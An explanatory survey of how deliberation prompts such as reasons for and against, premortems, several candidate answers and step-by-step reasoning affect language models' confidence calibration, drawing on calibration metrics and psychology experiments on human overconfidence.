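# Which structured deliberation prompts improve language model calibration and which harm it

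## Calibration, confidence and what a deliberation prompt is

A deliberation prompt is an instruction that tells a language model how to think about a question before it states a probability. The instruction may be to give reasons on one side or both, consider rival answers, explain how the forecast could fail, or just work in steps. Developers and researchers use these prompts hoping to get probabilities they can act on. For example, a program can accept an answer given with 95% confidence and send one at 55% to a person or a stronger model, but only if stated confidence roughly matches how often the answers are right. Psychologists first tried several of these techniques on people, who, like models, are often more confident than their accuracy warrants.

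A prompt can improve a model's probabilities in two separate ways. It can bring the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy, or it can make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Common measures mix these two effects to different degrees, so the definitions come first.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives that its own answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between such probabilities and how often the answers turn out true. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give the standard formal version. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

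P(answer correct | stated confidence = p) = p

If a model is well calibrated, four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's mean stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. A model that averages 90% confidence and gets 70% of its answers right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. A model that gave 60% confidence to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but still be badly calibrated, because all of its 60% answers would be right.

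Nearly all the research on deliberation prompts uses verbalized confidence, a probability that the model writes in its reply, either as a number or as a phrase such as "highly likely". Researchers can also compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, but companies that sell access to models usually keep those hidden. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which multiplies the computation required. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that verbalized confidence avoids both problems.

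Models tend to repeat the same few numbers when they state their confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten replies per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and most of the others clustered on a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the verbalized confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

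A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes on the way to its answer. An ordinary model will write one if asked to think step by step, while developers train a reasoning model to write a long one without such a request. According to Yoon and colleagues, that long chain typically includes trying alternative approaches, checking the answer and going back on earlier steps. Deliberation prompts ask for much of the same, so a prompt that adds something to an ordinary model may add little to a reasoning model. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the point at which a model states its confidence determines what information the confidence can draw on. A number stated before any reasoning can draw only on the question, while one stated at the end can also draw on the chain of thought and the answer.

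### Rating an answer and forecasting an event

Researchers test deliberation prompts on two tasks that look alike and differ in an important respect.

In one task the model rates an answer it has chosen. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on calibration research for the US Office of Naval Research, opens with an example that asks whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and how probable it is that the answer given is correct. With two options the scale runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone less than 50% confident should switch answers. In this task "for" and "against" have a fixed meaning, which goes back to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). A reason is supporting if it is evidence for the chosen answer or against the rejected one, and contradicting if it is evidence against the chosen answer or for the rejected one.

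In the other task, the model gives the probability of a future event. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used questions such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and their plainest prompt requested only a figure between 0% and 100%. This figure is the probability of "yes", not the model's confidence in an answer it has chosen. Li, Li and Cong (2026) note in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same binary prediction but express very different confidence.

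"For" and "against" now refer to the event. Suppose a model leans towards 20% for the bankruptcy. A reason against bankruptcy agrees with that leaning and may push the forecast down to 10%, which is further from the midpoint and so more confident. An instruction to list reasons against, which would lower confidence about the canal, can therefore raise it here. Getting the equivalent of a contradicting reason requires asking for a first forecast and then for reasons why that forecast might be wrong.

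The meaning of overconfidence also changes. The mean forecast minus the frequency of "yes" measures a lean towards "yes", which is a different fault. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which people judged images of blood cells, distinguishes this lean from over-extremity, meaning probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the judge's knowledge warrants. If a forecaster says 10% for half the events and 90% for the rest, and the true frequencies are 30% and 70% respectively, the average forecast is correct at 50% even though every forecast is too extreme.

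### The families of prompt

Nine kinds of instruction cover most of the experiments. In the table, words in quotation marks come from prompts that researchers used. The prompts asking for reasons, on one side or both, come from Koriat and colleagues, who wrote them for human subjects. The request for several guesses comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), and the requests for base rates and step-by-step work come from Schoenegger and colleagues. The fault-finding instruction comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that write software. The remaining wordings are typical examples.

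| Family | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Supporting reasons | Write down "one reason that supports your decision". |
| Contradicting reasons | Write down the best reason against the answer you chose. |
| Both sides | List reasons "favoring and opposing each of the answers". |
| Several candidate answers | "Provide your k best guesses and the probability that each is correct". |
| Premortem | Imagine that your forecast has turned out wrong, and explain what happened. |
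| Base rate first | "What is the historical frequency of similar events?" Start there, then adjust. |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Approach this question step-by-step, explaining your reasoning at each stage". |
| Self-critique | "Your job is to find problems: edge cases, failure modes, gaps." |
| Debate | Let one speaker argue for each side, then judge and give a probability. |

Deliberation prompts are loosely defined. Self-critique ranges from a neutral second look to a search for flaws, and Mei and colleagues tested both. A debate may take place between several models or within one reply. Schoenegger and colleagues also tried a bare warning against overconfidence, which is a borderline case because it calls for caution without naming anything specific to think about.

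### Three measures

Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right (or, for a forecast, if the event happened) and 0 otherwise. If we sort the answers into bins by confidence, bin k holds a share wₖ of all answers, with mean confidence pₖ and share correct qₖ.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

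ECE = Σₖ wₖ |qₖ − pₖ|

It is easy to read, but *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) warns that the result depends on the number of bins. The more serious defect is that a model can score a perfect zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this "absurd" because it discards all the model's information about individual cases.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

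Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if the true chance of an event is q, a stated probability p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.

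The same algebra, applied bin by bin, splits the score into parts. Within bin k, a share qₖ of the answers is right and has squared error (1 − pₖ)², and the others have squared error pₖ². The bin's average works out as (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Let ȳ be the overall share correct. Summed over the bins, the leftover terms qₖ(1 − qₖ) equal ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread of the qₖ around ȳ. The result is a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

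Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is calibration error, which many papers call "reliability" even though a high value is bad. The term with the minus sign is resolution, which measures discrimination and grows as the bins differ more in how often their answers are right. The last term is outcome uncertainty. In forecasting it depends only on the question set, so no prompt can change it. When a model rates its own answers, though, ȳ is the model's accuracy, and a prompt that leads to better answers lowers the term without any gain in self-knowledge. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers it from 0.21 to 0.16. This also reduces overconfidence by ten percentage points if the model's stated confidence stays the same. Any fair comparison of prompts therefore has to consider accuracy as well.

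Differences between Brier scores tend to be small. Li and colleagues tested models on prediction-market questions about events after their training data ended. Six Claude and Qwen models scored between 0.183 and 0.234 on these questions, and a constant forecast at the base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened) scored 0.216. An improvement of 0.02 is therefore worth having, but it is hard to establish. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of that size over a market's prices takes about 350 resolved questions.

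AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so it stays the same if the model inflates them all by the same amount. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues against using AUROC by itself for this reason.

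No single number measures everything a user might care about. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* constructs two perfectly calibrated judges with identical resolution. The first gives probabilities of 0%, 50% or 100%, mostly 50%, and the second gives 21% or 79% equally often. A doctor who treats whenever the probability exceeds 25% does better with the first judge, while a doctor whose threshold is 50% does better with the second.

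### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and states 90% confidence every time. All the answers fall in one confidence bin, so ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

A model gives the same 100 answers under two prompts, and 70 of them are right. With prompt A, it states 70% confidence in every answer. With prompt B, it states 85% confidence in 70 answers, of which 60 are right, and 35% in the other 30, of which 10 are right.

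| | Mean confidence | ECE | Calibration error (Brier term) | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 90% | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Prompt A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 70% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.058 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Prompt B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 of them and ties in 800. Counting each tie as half gives (1,200 + 400) / 2,100, or 0.76.

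Both prompts remove the overconfidence completely, and prompt A has a slightly lower ECE. But prompt A gives all 100 answers the same confidence, so it doesn't help a user decide which ones to check. With prompt B, the user can check the 30 doubtful answers and find 20 of the 30 mistakes.

Prompt A lowers confidence by 20 points on both right and wrong answers, while Prompt B lowers it by an average of about 12 points on right answers and 38 on wrong ones. Kaddour and colleagues call the first pattern a uniform shift and the second a differential shift, and they test for them by comparing the average drop on right answers with the average drop on wrong ones. This comparison is a rough guide, because the ranking of individual answers can change a little even when both averages fall by the same amount, so AUROC is worth checking too.

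### What recalibration can do without a prompt

A uniform shift is cheap to get by other means. Recalibration is a statistical correction, fitted on past outcomes, that maps stated probabilities to better ones. Platt scaling, a common method, takes the log-odds of the stated probability, multiplies by a slope a, adds a constant b, and converts back:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b))

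Temperature scaling keeps only the slope, written as division by a "temperature". In the example, a temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70% and reproduces prompt A exactly. But temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, which matters for a weak, overconfident model. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which a small Gemma model's ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling.

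Neither method can match prompt B, because each gives equal inputs equal outputs, and without a prompt the model reports 90% for every answer. More generally, Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the answers, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Similarly, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that temperature scaling lowered confidence across all questions and reduced ECE, but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Training can also reduce ECE without raising AUROC, as happened when Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence.

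Recalibration requires a record of past outcomes, but the record can be short. In *Pinocchio* (2026), recalibrating a separate confidence estimator on about 100 labelled answers from a new subject area cut its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but did not restore the discrimination it had lost on the unfamiliar material. Someone who has no such record for a new kind of question may still benefit from a prompt that shifts confidence uniformly, if the shift is in the right direction and about the right size.

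Recalibration is also a good test of how a prompt affects confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* applied it to people's judgments from before and after they saw an image classifier's cautious probabilities. Recalibrating both sets of judgments removes any purely global adjustment, so any remaining difference is in how much the judgments reveal about individual cases. The same test for a prompt is to recalibrate the model's confidence with and without it, on the same questions, and check whether the prompt still has an advantage. Few experiments on deliberation prompts do this, and many leave only AUROC or what can be inferred from the Brier score.

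## Human experiments on reasons for and against an answer

Much of the case for asking people, and now models, why they might be wrong goes back to two experiments that Koriat and colleagues published in 1980. Earlier studies had found that people were too sure of their general knowledge, and that about 20% of the answers they called certain were wrong. The three psychologists suspected that people who lean towards an answer look for evidence that supports it and disregard evidence against it. If so, having people write down the evidence on both sides should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

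### Listing every reason before choosing

In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered two sets of ten questions, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set, the volunteers chose an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For the second set, they first filled in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings. They rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, and then chose an answer. Each question took about three minutes. Koriat and colleagues left out five people who skipped some probabilities or misused the scale, and analysed the other 68.

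| | No reasons | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Calibration error (Brier term) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.221 |

Calibration error fell by about three quarters, to a level that Koriat and colleagues called "one of the best we have ever observed". Only 2.3 points of the 6.3-point drop in overconfidence came from lower mean confidence. The other 4 points came from more correct answers, and that gain in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself.

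The Brier score shows a similar pattern. A little under half of its improvement came from calibration, about a third from higher accuracy, and about a quarter from resolution. Resolution doubled, which suggests that the table of reasons helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but this change wasn't significant either (the t-statistic was 1.64, and about 2 is needed). The experiment therefore gives good evidence of better calibration but only weak evidence of better discrimination.

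The improvement could also have come from practice, because everyone answered the plain questions first, or from the extra effort of filling in the table.

### Giving one reason after choosing

Koriat and colleagues designed the second experiment to address both objections and to find out which kind of reason mattered. They recruited 200 new volunteers, who first answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For each of 30 more questions, the volunteers chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then gave their probability. One group wrote the best supporting reason they could think of, another wrote the best contradicting reason, and the third wrote one of each.

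| Task | People | Share correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting reason | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting reason | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The only significant change in the table is the fall in calibration error among people who wrote a contradicting reason. Their overconfidence also fell, but not significantly.

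In this experiment, reasons against an answer reduced overconfidence, but reasons in favour did not increase it, although summaries commonly say they did. People who wrote a supporting reason were, if anything, slightly less confident than before, and nothing about their judgments changed significantly. Koriat and colleagues concluded that the instruction added nothing because people already do roughly the same thing when someone asks how sure they are. The null result also serves as a control, because if practice or effort had caused the improvement in the first experiment, the supporting group should have improved too.

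People found it hard to produce contradicting reasons. Of the 66 people asked to write them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues excluded those 11 from the main analysis. The improvement in calibration remained significant when they were included.

The experimenters were surprised that the third task did not improve calibration, since it asked for one supporting and one contradicting reason, and contradicting reasons had helped on their own while supporting reasons had made no difference. They noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group were often secondary to the supporting ones, for example qualifying them or casting doubt on them. They also wondered whether it mattered that people had chosen an answer before writing, so they had another 44 people write one reason in favour of each answer and then choose. Calibration did not improve in this group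 either.

The evidence for a real difference between these tasks is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote a contradicting reason and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind. Before writing any reasons, the three groups already had calibration errors ranging from 0.012 to 0.020, a wider spread than the effect. This experiment alone is therefore not enough to conclude that one contradicting reason improves calibration while a balanced pair does not. A safer conclusion is that a single reason of any kind improves calibration much less than a full survey of the evidence.

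### What confidence depended on

Koriat and colleagues also used the tables from the first experiment to check which reasons went with high confidence. They correlated each stated probability with the strength rating of the first reason in each cell. The correlation was 0.66 for reasons in favour of the chosen answer and 0.39 for reasons against the rejected one. For contradicting reasons it was practically zero (0.00 for reasons in favour of the rejected answer and −0.02 for reasons against the chosen one). Mean confidence was under 60% when people rated their first reason for the chosen answer below 3, and about 90% when they rated it 7.

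This looks inconsistent with the benefit of contradicting reasons, because it is unclear how they could improve calibration if confidence ignores them. The proposed explanation is that having to look for contradicting reasons makes people less confident in general, while they still use supporting reasons to decide how confident to be about each question. The effect would be close to a uniform shift, as the term is used for model prompts, because people lower their confidence on all questions and learn little about which of their answers are doubtful. This explanation is a conjecture, and the doubling of resolution in the same experiment is evidence against it, but the evidence is weak either way.

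### When explaining does raise confidence

Inflated confidence does appear in experiments where people explain or imagine an outcome that the experimenter has picked. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the first clear demonstration to Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in 1977. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained in writing why a later event might have happened, such as the patient's suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they thought it more likely afterwards. Later experiments found the same effect with elections, sports and people's own future performance, and in one the effect was still present a week later.

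Imagining an outcome can make people judge it more likely, even if they don't explain why it might happen. The first experiment in Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) involved 97 undergraduates and the 1976 American presidential election. OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic* reports that participants imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and that imagining an event made people judge it more likely in both of Carroll's experiments. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

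Koehler reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed another mechanism. To explain why something happened, a person has to assume for the moment that it did. This assumption affects which evidence the person looks for and how well that evidence seems to fit, so other possibilities get less consideration. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it.

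Early in the 1993 baseball season, Hirt and Markman gave 115 people who followed baseball detailed reports on the seven teams in one division and asked them how likely the Montreal Expos were to finish first. People who went straight to the question gave an average of 45.9%. Those who first imagined that the Expos had won, and wrote down evidence that might have predicted it, gave an average of 68.6%. The task raised the estimate by almost 23 points without supplying any new facts about the team. It had less effect on people who scored higher on a test of baseball knowledge.

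Giving supporting reasons had no effect in Koriat's experiment, but explaining an outcome had a large effect on the baseball fans. The difference is most likely due to who chose the claim. Koriat's volunteers defended an answer they had just chosen, and presumably already had reasons for it in mind. The fans explained an outcome assigned to them, and many would otherwise have thought more about other teams. The tasks also differed in size, since the volunteers gave a single reason and the fans gave a full account of how the outcome came about. Neither experiment tested these differences directly, but they matter for prompts because an instruction can ask a model to defend its own answer or to argue for one it did not choose.

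### Explaining a second outcome

If explaining one outcome inflates people's estimate of its probability, explaining another might lower that estimate again. Hirt and Markman tested this in the same baseball experiment by asking some participants to explain a win by the Expos and then a win by a second team.

| Task before the forecast | Mean probability that the Expos finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
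| Explain an Expos win | 68.6% |
| Then explain a win by the St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Then explain a win by the Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
| Then explain a win by another team of one's choice | 45.1% |
| Then explain a win by the Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The Marlins were a new team, and new teams usually do badly in their first season. Explaining a Marlins win made almost no difference. The second outcome has to be one that people can take seriously, which is a problem for any procedure that asks for an alternative without checking how plausible it is.

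In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hirt and Markman gave students the files of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including their answers to a risk-taking test. Half of each firefighter's answers were risky and half were cautious, so the files contained no evidence of a link between risk-taking and success. Students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32. Those who explained why risk-takers would make better firefighters estimated 0.65, and those who explained why risk-takers would make worse ones estimated −0.17. Six other groups each explained two different relationships, and their estimates all fell between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the estimate from students who explained nothing.

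Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation makes the outcome seem less predictable, and that people then think of further possibilities themselves. In line with this, students who had explained two relationships mentioned ones they had not been asked about as often as ones they had. The results from the six groups rule out two simpler accounts of the correction. People were not merely averaging the outcomes they explained, because those who explained a positive link and no link gave estimates no higher than those who explained a negative link and no link. They were not confused either, because their estimates did not move to the middle of the scale and they did not report less confidence in them.

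The idea also held up in a more unusual experiment with 548 students and a fictional high-school football game. Explaining two wins by the same team, one close and one convincing, removed the bias as fully as explaining a win by each team. Students who explained the two wins still remembered a larger share of facts favouring that team than students who had explained nothing, but their predictions no longer favoured it. A second explanation was apparently enough to weaken the effect of the first.

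These results show only that a second explanation undid the error introduced by the first, although they are often grouped with Koriat's as evidence for "considering the opposite". In all three experiments, the second explanation brought people back to where they would have been with no task. The firefighter estimates returned to about 0.3, although the files supported a correlation of zero. There is no sign that giving both explanations improved anyone's judgment compared with giving neither. None of the three experiments could measure calibration, since that requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

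*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) had already applied the same principle to biases that involve no stated probability. Its two experiments, with 150 participants in total, examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues to suit their existing views and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In their review of the field, Hirt and Markman count this work as a success for considering the opposite, along with a 1985 study by Hoch in which the technique reduced overconfidence. Koriat and his co-authors cite a similar result for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Having people explain how a different outcome could have come about greatly reduced the bias, while telling them about it or urging them to work harder did not reduce it.

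### Failed replications and the lawyers

In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) call the 1980 findings promising but report that later researchers had difficulty replicating them. They cite Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982), who studied forecasts, and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992).

By then some psychologists doubted that neglected evidence caused overconfidence at all. According to Sieck and colleagues, *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) attributes overconfidence to the test questions. Experimenters tend to pick unusually tricky ones, on which knowledge that is normally reliable leads people to the wrong answer. Other researchers pointed to random error. If people have an accurate sense of their chances of being right but add noise when they turn it into a number, the highest numbers will include many that noise has pushed upwards,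 and accuracy will fall short of them. If either account fully explained overconfidence, thinking of a contradicting reason would not supply missing evidence, and any benefit would have to come from lowering the numbers in general.

In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by collecting predictions from 481 American lawyers about real cases. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the largest study in the country to use actual cases. Each lawyer picked a case due to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and estimated the probability of achieving that outcome or better. Before giving the estimate, 212 of the lawyers were supposed to list reasons why they might fail. The other 269 gave their estimate without listing reasons. After the cases ended, the researchers compared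 the outcomes with the lawyers' goals.

The lawyers were overconfident, with a mean estimate of 64.3% and a success rate of about 57%. The mean estimate was the same whether or not they had listed reasons for failure. Among lawyers who gave estimates above 60%, where the bias was worst, the two groups were similarly overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found a difference only among lawyers who gave estimates below 45%. Those who had listed no reasons were far too pessimistic, while those who had listed some were well calibrated. This difference could easily be chance, because the subgroups had only 27 and 38 lawyers and the researchers had not predicted it.

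One limit of the null result is that 18 lawyers in the reasons group declined to name any reasons, yet the analysis still counts them in that group. But 18 people are unlikely to explain a difference of zero between groups of this size. A better explanation may be that trial lawyers spend months preparing for the other side's arguments, so a request to list them may have added nothing new. Koriat gave the same kind of explanation for supporting reasons.

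The lawyers' task resembles a premortem but leaves out the central step, in which people imagine that they have already failed and explain why. The lawyers only said why they might fail. If Koehler is right about temporary assumptions, the missing step should matter because it leads people to treat failure as true. A premortem would then lower confidence by the same process that raised estimates of the Expos' chances. That process doesn't depend on whether the original forecast was too high, so a premortem could harm a forecaster who was already well calibrated.

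### Judging each answer on its own

Sieck and colleagues thought that asking for reasons was itself the problem. In their view, people settle on the answer that feels more familiar, search their memory for an explanation of why it is true, and hardly consider the other one. Memory isn't organised into reasons for and against, so asking for such lists may disrupt the search. As a simpler remedy, they tried showing people one answer at a time and asking how likely it was to be true, as if the other did not exist.

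The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, so the experimenters rescaled them. If a person gives the chosen answer 90% and the other answer 30%, the final confidence is 90 / (90 + 30), or 75%. The formula can also raise confidence, for example from 80% to 89% when the other answer gets 10%.

Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students a personal finance quiz that paired each right answer with either a tempting wrong answer or a weaker one. Having students choose an answer and then judge each one separately reduced both confidence and overconfidence compared with the usual procedure. It also made students' confidence depend more on how tempting the wrong answer was. The standardised difference in confidence between questions with weaker and tempting wrong answers was 0.67, compared with 0.15 under the usual procedure. This is some evidence of a differential shift, since confidence fell most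 on the questions where mistakes were more likely.

In a second experiment, with 141 students, one group also explained in writing why each answer might be true. Overconfidence fell further, and on some questions the students became underconfident. The confidence of the group that wrote explanations again varied most with the plausibility of the wrong answer, but this time the differences between groups were not significant. The procedure clearly lowers confidence, but the evidence that it does so more when the wrong answer is plausible comes mainly from the first experiment.

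### Considering what one does not know

When people list reasons against an answer, they are still listing things they know. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns* that people are overconfident partly because they overlook what they don't know. As an alternative to asking for contradicting reasons, they ask people for two pieces of missing information that would help settle the question. Asked which of four cars has the largest engine, for example, someone might write that they don't know what a Mazda CX-5 is.

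They compared this prompt with a request for reasons in favour of the rejected answers. The first comparison used 254 students and eight difficult questions with four options each.

| Prompt | Mean confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

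The two prompts reduced overconfidence in different ways. Looking for reasons in favour of another answer did not change confidence but raised accuracy, presumably because some people found a better answer and switched. Listing unknowns lowered confidence, with no significant change in accuracy. Overconfidence did not differ significantly between the two prompts.

In the next comparison, Walters and colleagues answered the objection about tricky questions by drawing questions at random from a pool of 778,169. They analysed the answers of 250 people, who completed ten questions without a prompt and ten with one. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Giving reasons for the rejected answer reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4, which was not significant, and this time did not improve accuracy. The difference between the two prompts was again not significant.

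This experiment also comes closer than most to testing whether a prompt lowers confidence only where people are overconfident. The questions came from nine subjects, and Walters and colleagues separated the four on which people were normally overconfident from the five on which they were not. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on the first four. On the other five, where people were already slightly underconfident, it changed the average only from −2.6 to −3.9. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063).

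A result from the same paper gives some reason to doubt that selectivity between subjects extends to telling right answers from wrong ones within a subject. In an initial study, 134 students listed whatever made them more or less confident and later rated how much each item concerned something unknown. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, a student's confidence in that question was 3.7 percentage points lower, but the chance of being right was 3.3 points higher. Walters and colleagues had not predicted this result, which rests on three questions per person. If it held generally, awareness of unknowns would improve calibration on average while pushing confidence in the wrong direction on individual questions.

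### When looking for the other side backfires

Searching for counterarguments can also raise confidence. Sieck and colleagues warn that people may struggle to find reasons against the answer they favour and become surer of it as a result, citing Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) and Yates and colleagues (1992).

Research on memory has shown the underlying effect. People who recalled six occasions on which they had behaved assertively rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall twelve. The second group took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive. When the experimenters gave people a reason to discount that difficulty, its influence disappeared. Someone who has to produce a dozen objections to a forecast may likewise struggle after the fourth and conclude that there are few good objections.

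This may help explain why Koriat's table of reasons worked. Participants were asked for all the reasons they could find, but there was no quota, so they could stop when they ran out. They wrote an average of only 3.2 reasons per question across all four cells.

Another way to bring in the opposing view is to ask for a second estimate and average it with the first. Researchers who ran five studies with more than 6,000 participants describe this method in the magazine Behavioral Scientist. They asked people to guess a quantity, then guess again as a friend they often disagree with would. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more than averaging two ordinary guesses did. Taking the view of a friend they usually agree with did not have this benefit.

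The method failed when the true answer lay near the end of the scale. When people were asked what percentage of American adults own a mobile phone (the answer was 95%), those who took the disagreeing friend's view made more extreme second guesses, and their averages were worse. The studies dealt with quantities, not event probabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who starts near 2% has almost no room to guess lower, so a strongly contrasting second estimate can only raise the average.

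## Question-answering tests of candidate answers and explanations

Questions with known answers allow a fairly clean test of a deliberation prompt, because researchers can keep the model and questions the same, change only the instruction, and measure how confidence and accuracy change. In an influential early example, the 2023 paper *Just Ask for Calibration*, researchers at Harvard and Stanford asked models for several guesses instead of one.

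### Several guesses instead of one

The paper tested gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old, on questions about general knowledge (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). With the simplest prompt, the models gave one guess and its probability. With others, they gave two or four guesses, each with a probability, and the most probable guess counted as the answer. Another version had the models reason step by step first. The table gives the ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo.

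| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.071 | 0.243 | 0.383 |
| Two guesses | 0.048 | 0.140 | 0.362 |
| Four guesses | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.199 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.112 | 0.325 | 0.425 |

Four guesses also helped GPT-4, cutting its ECE from 0.211 to 0.054 on SciQ and from 0.345 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA.

These results look like those of Koriat's second experiment, in which contradicting reasons improved calibration and supporting ones did not. With gpt-3.5-turbo, thinking of other answers reduced ECE and reasoning towards a single answer raised it. But the prompt elicits only alternative answers, without reasons why they might be right or why the model's top answer might be wrong. Listing alternatives can also lower confidence by arithmetic alone. If only one answer can be right, the probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%, so any probability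 the model gives to three other guesses leaves less for its top answer. A model could do this on every question without assessing whether the alternatives were plausible.

The harm from step-by-step reasoning is also less clear than it appears in the table. When the researchers asked for one guess and then requested its probability in a separate message, ECE was 0.350 on SciQ and 0.135 on TriviaQA, higher than with step-by-step reasoning. Moving the probability request to a separate message can therefore harm calibration as much as adding the reasoning.

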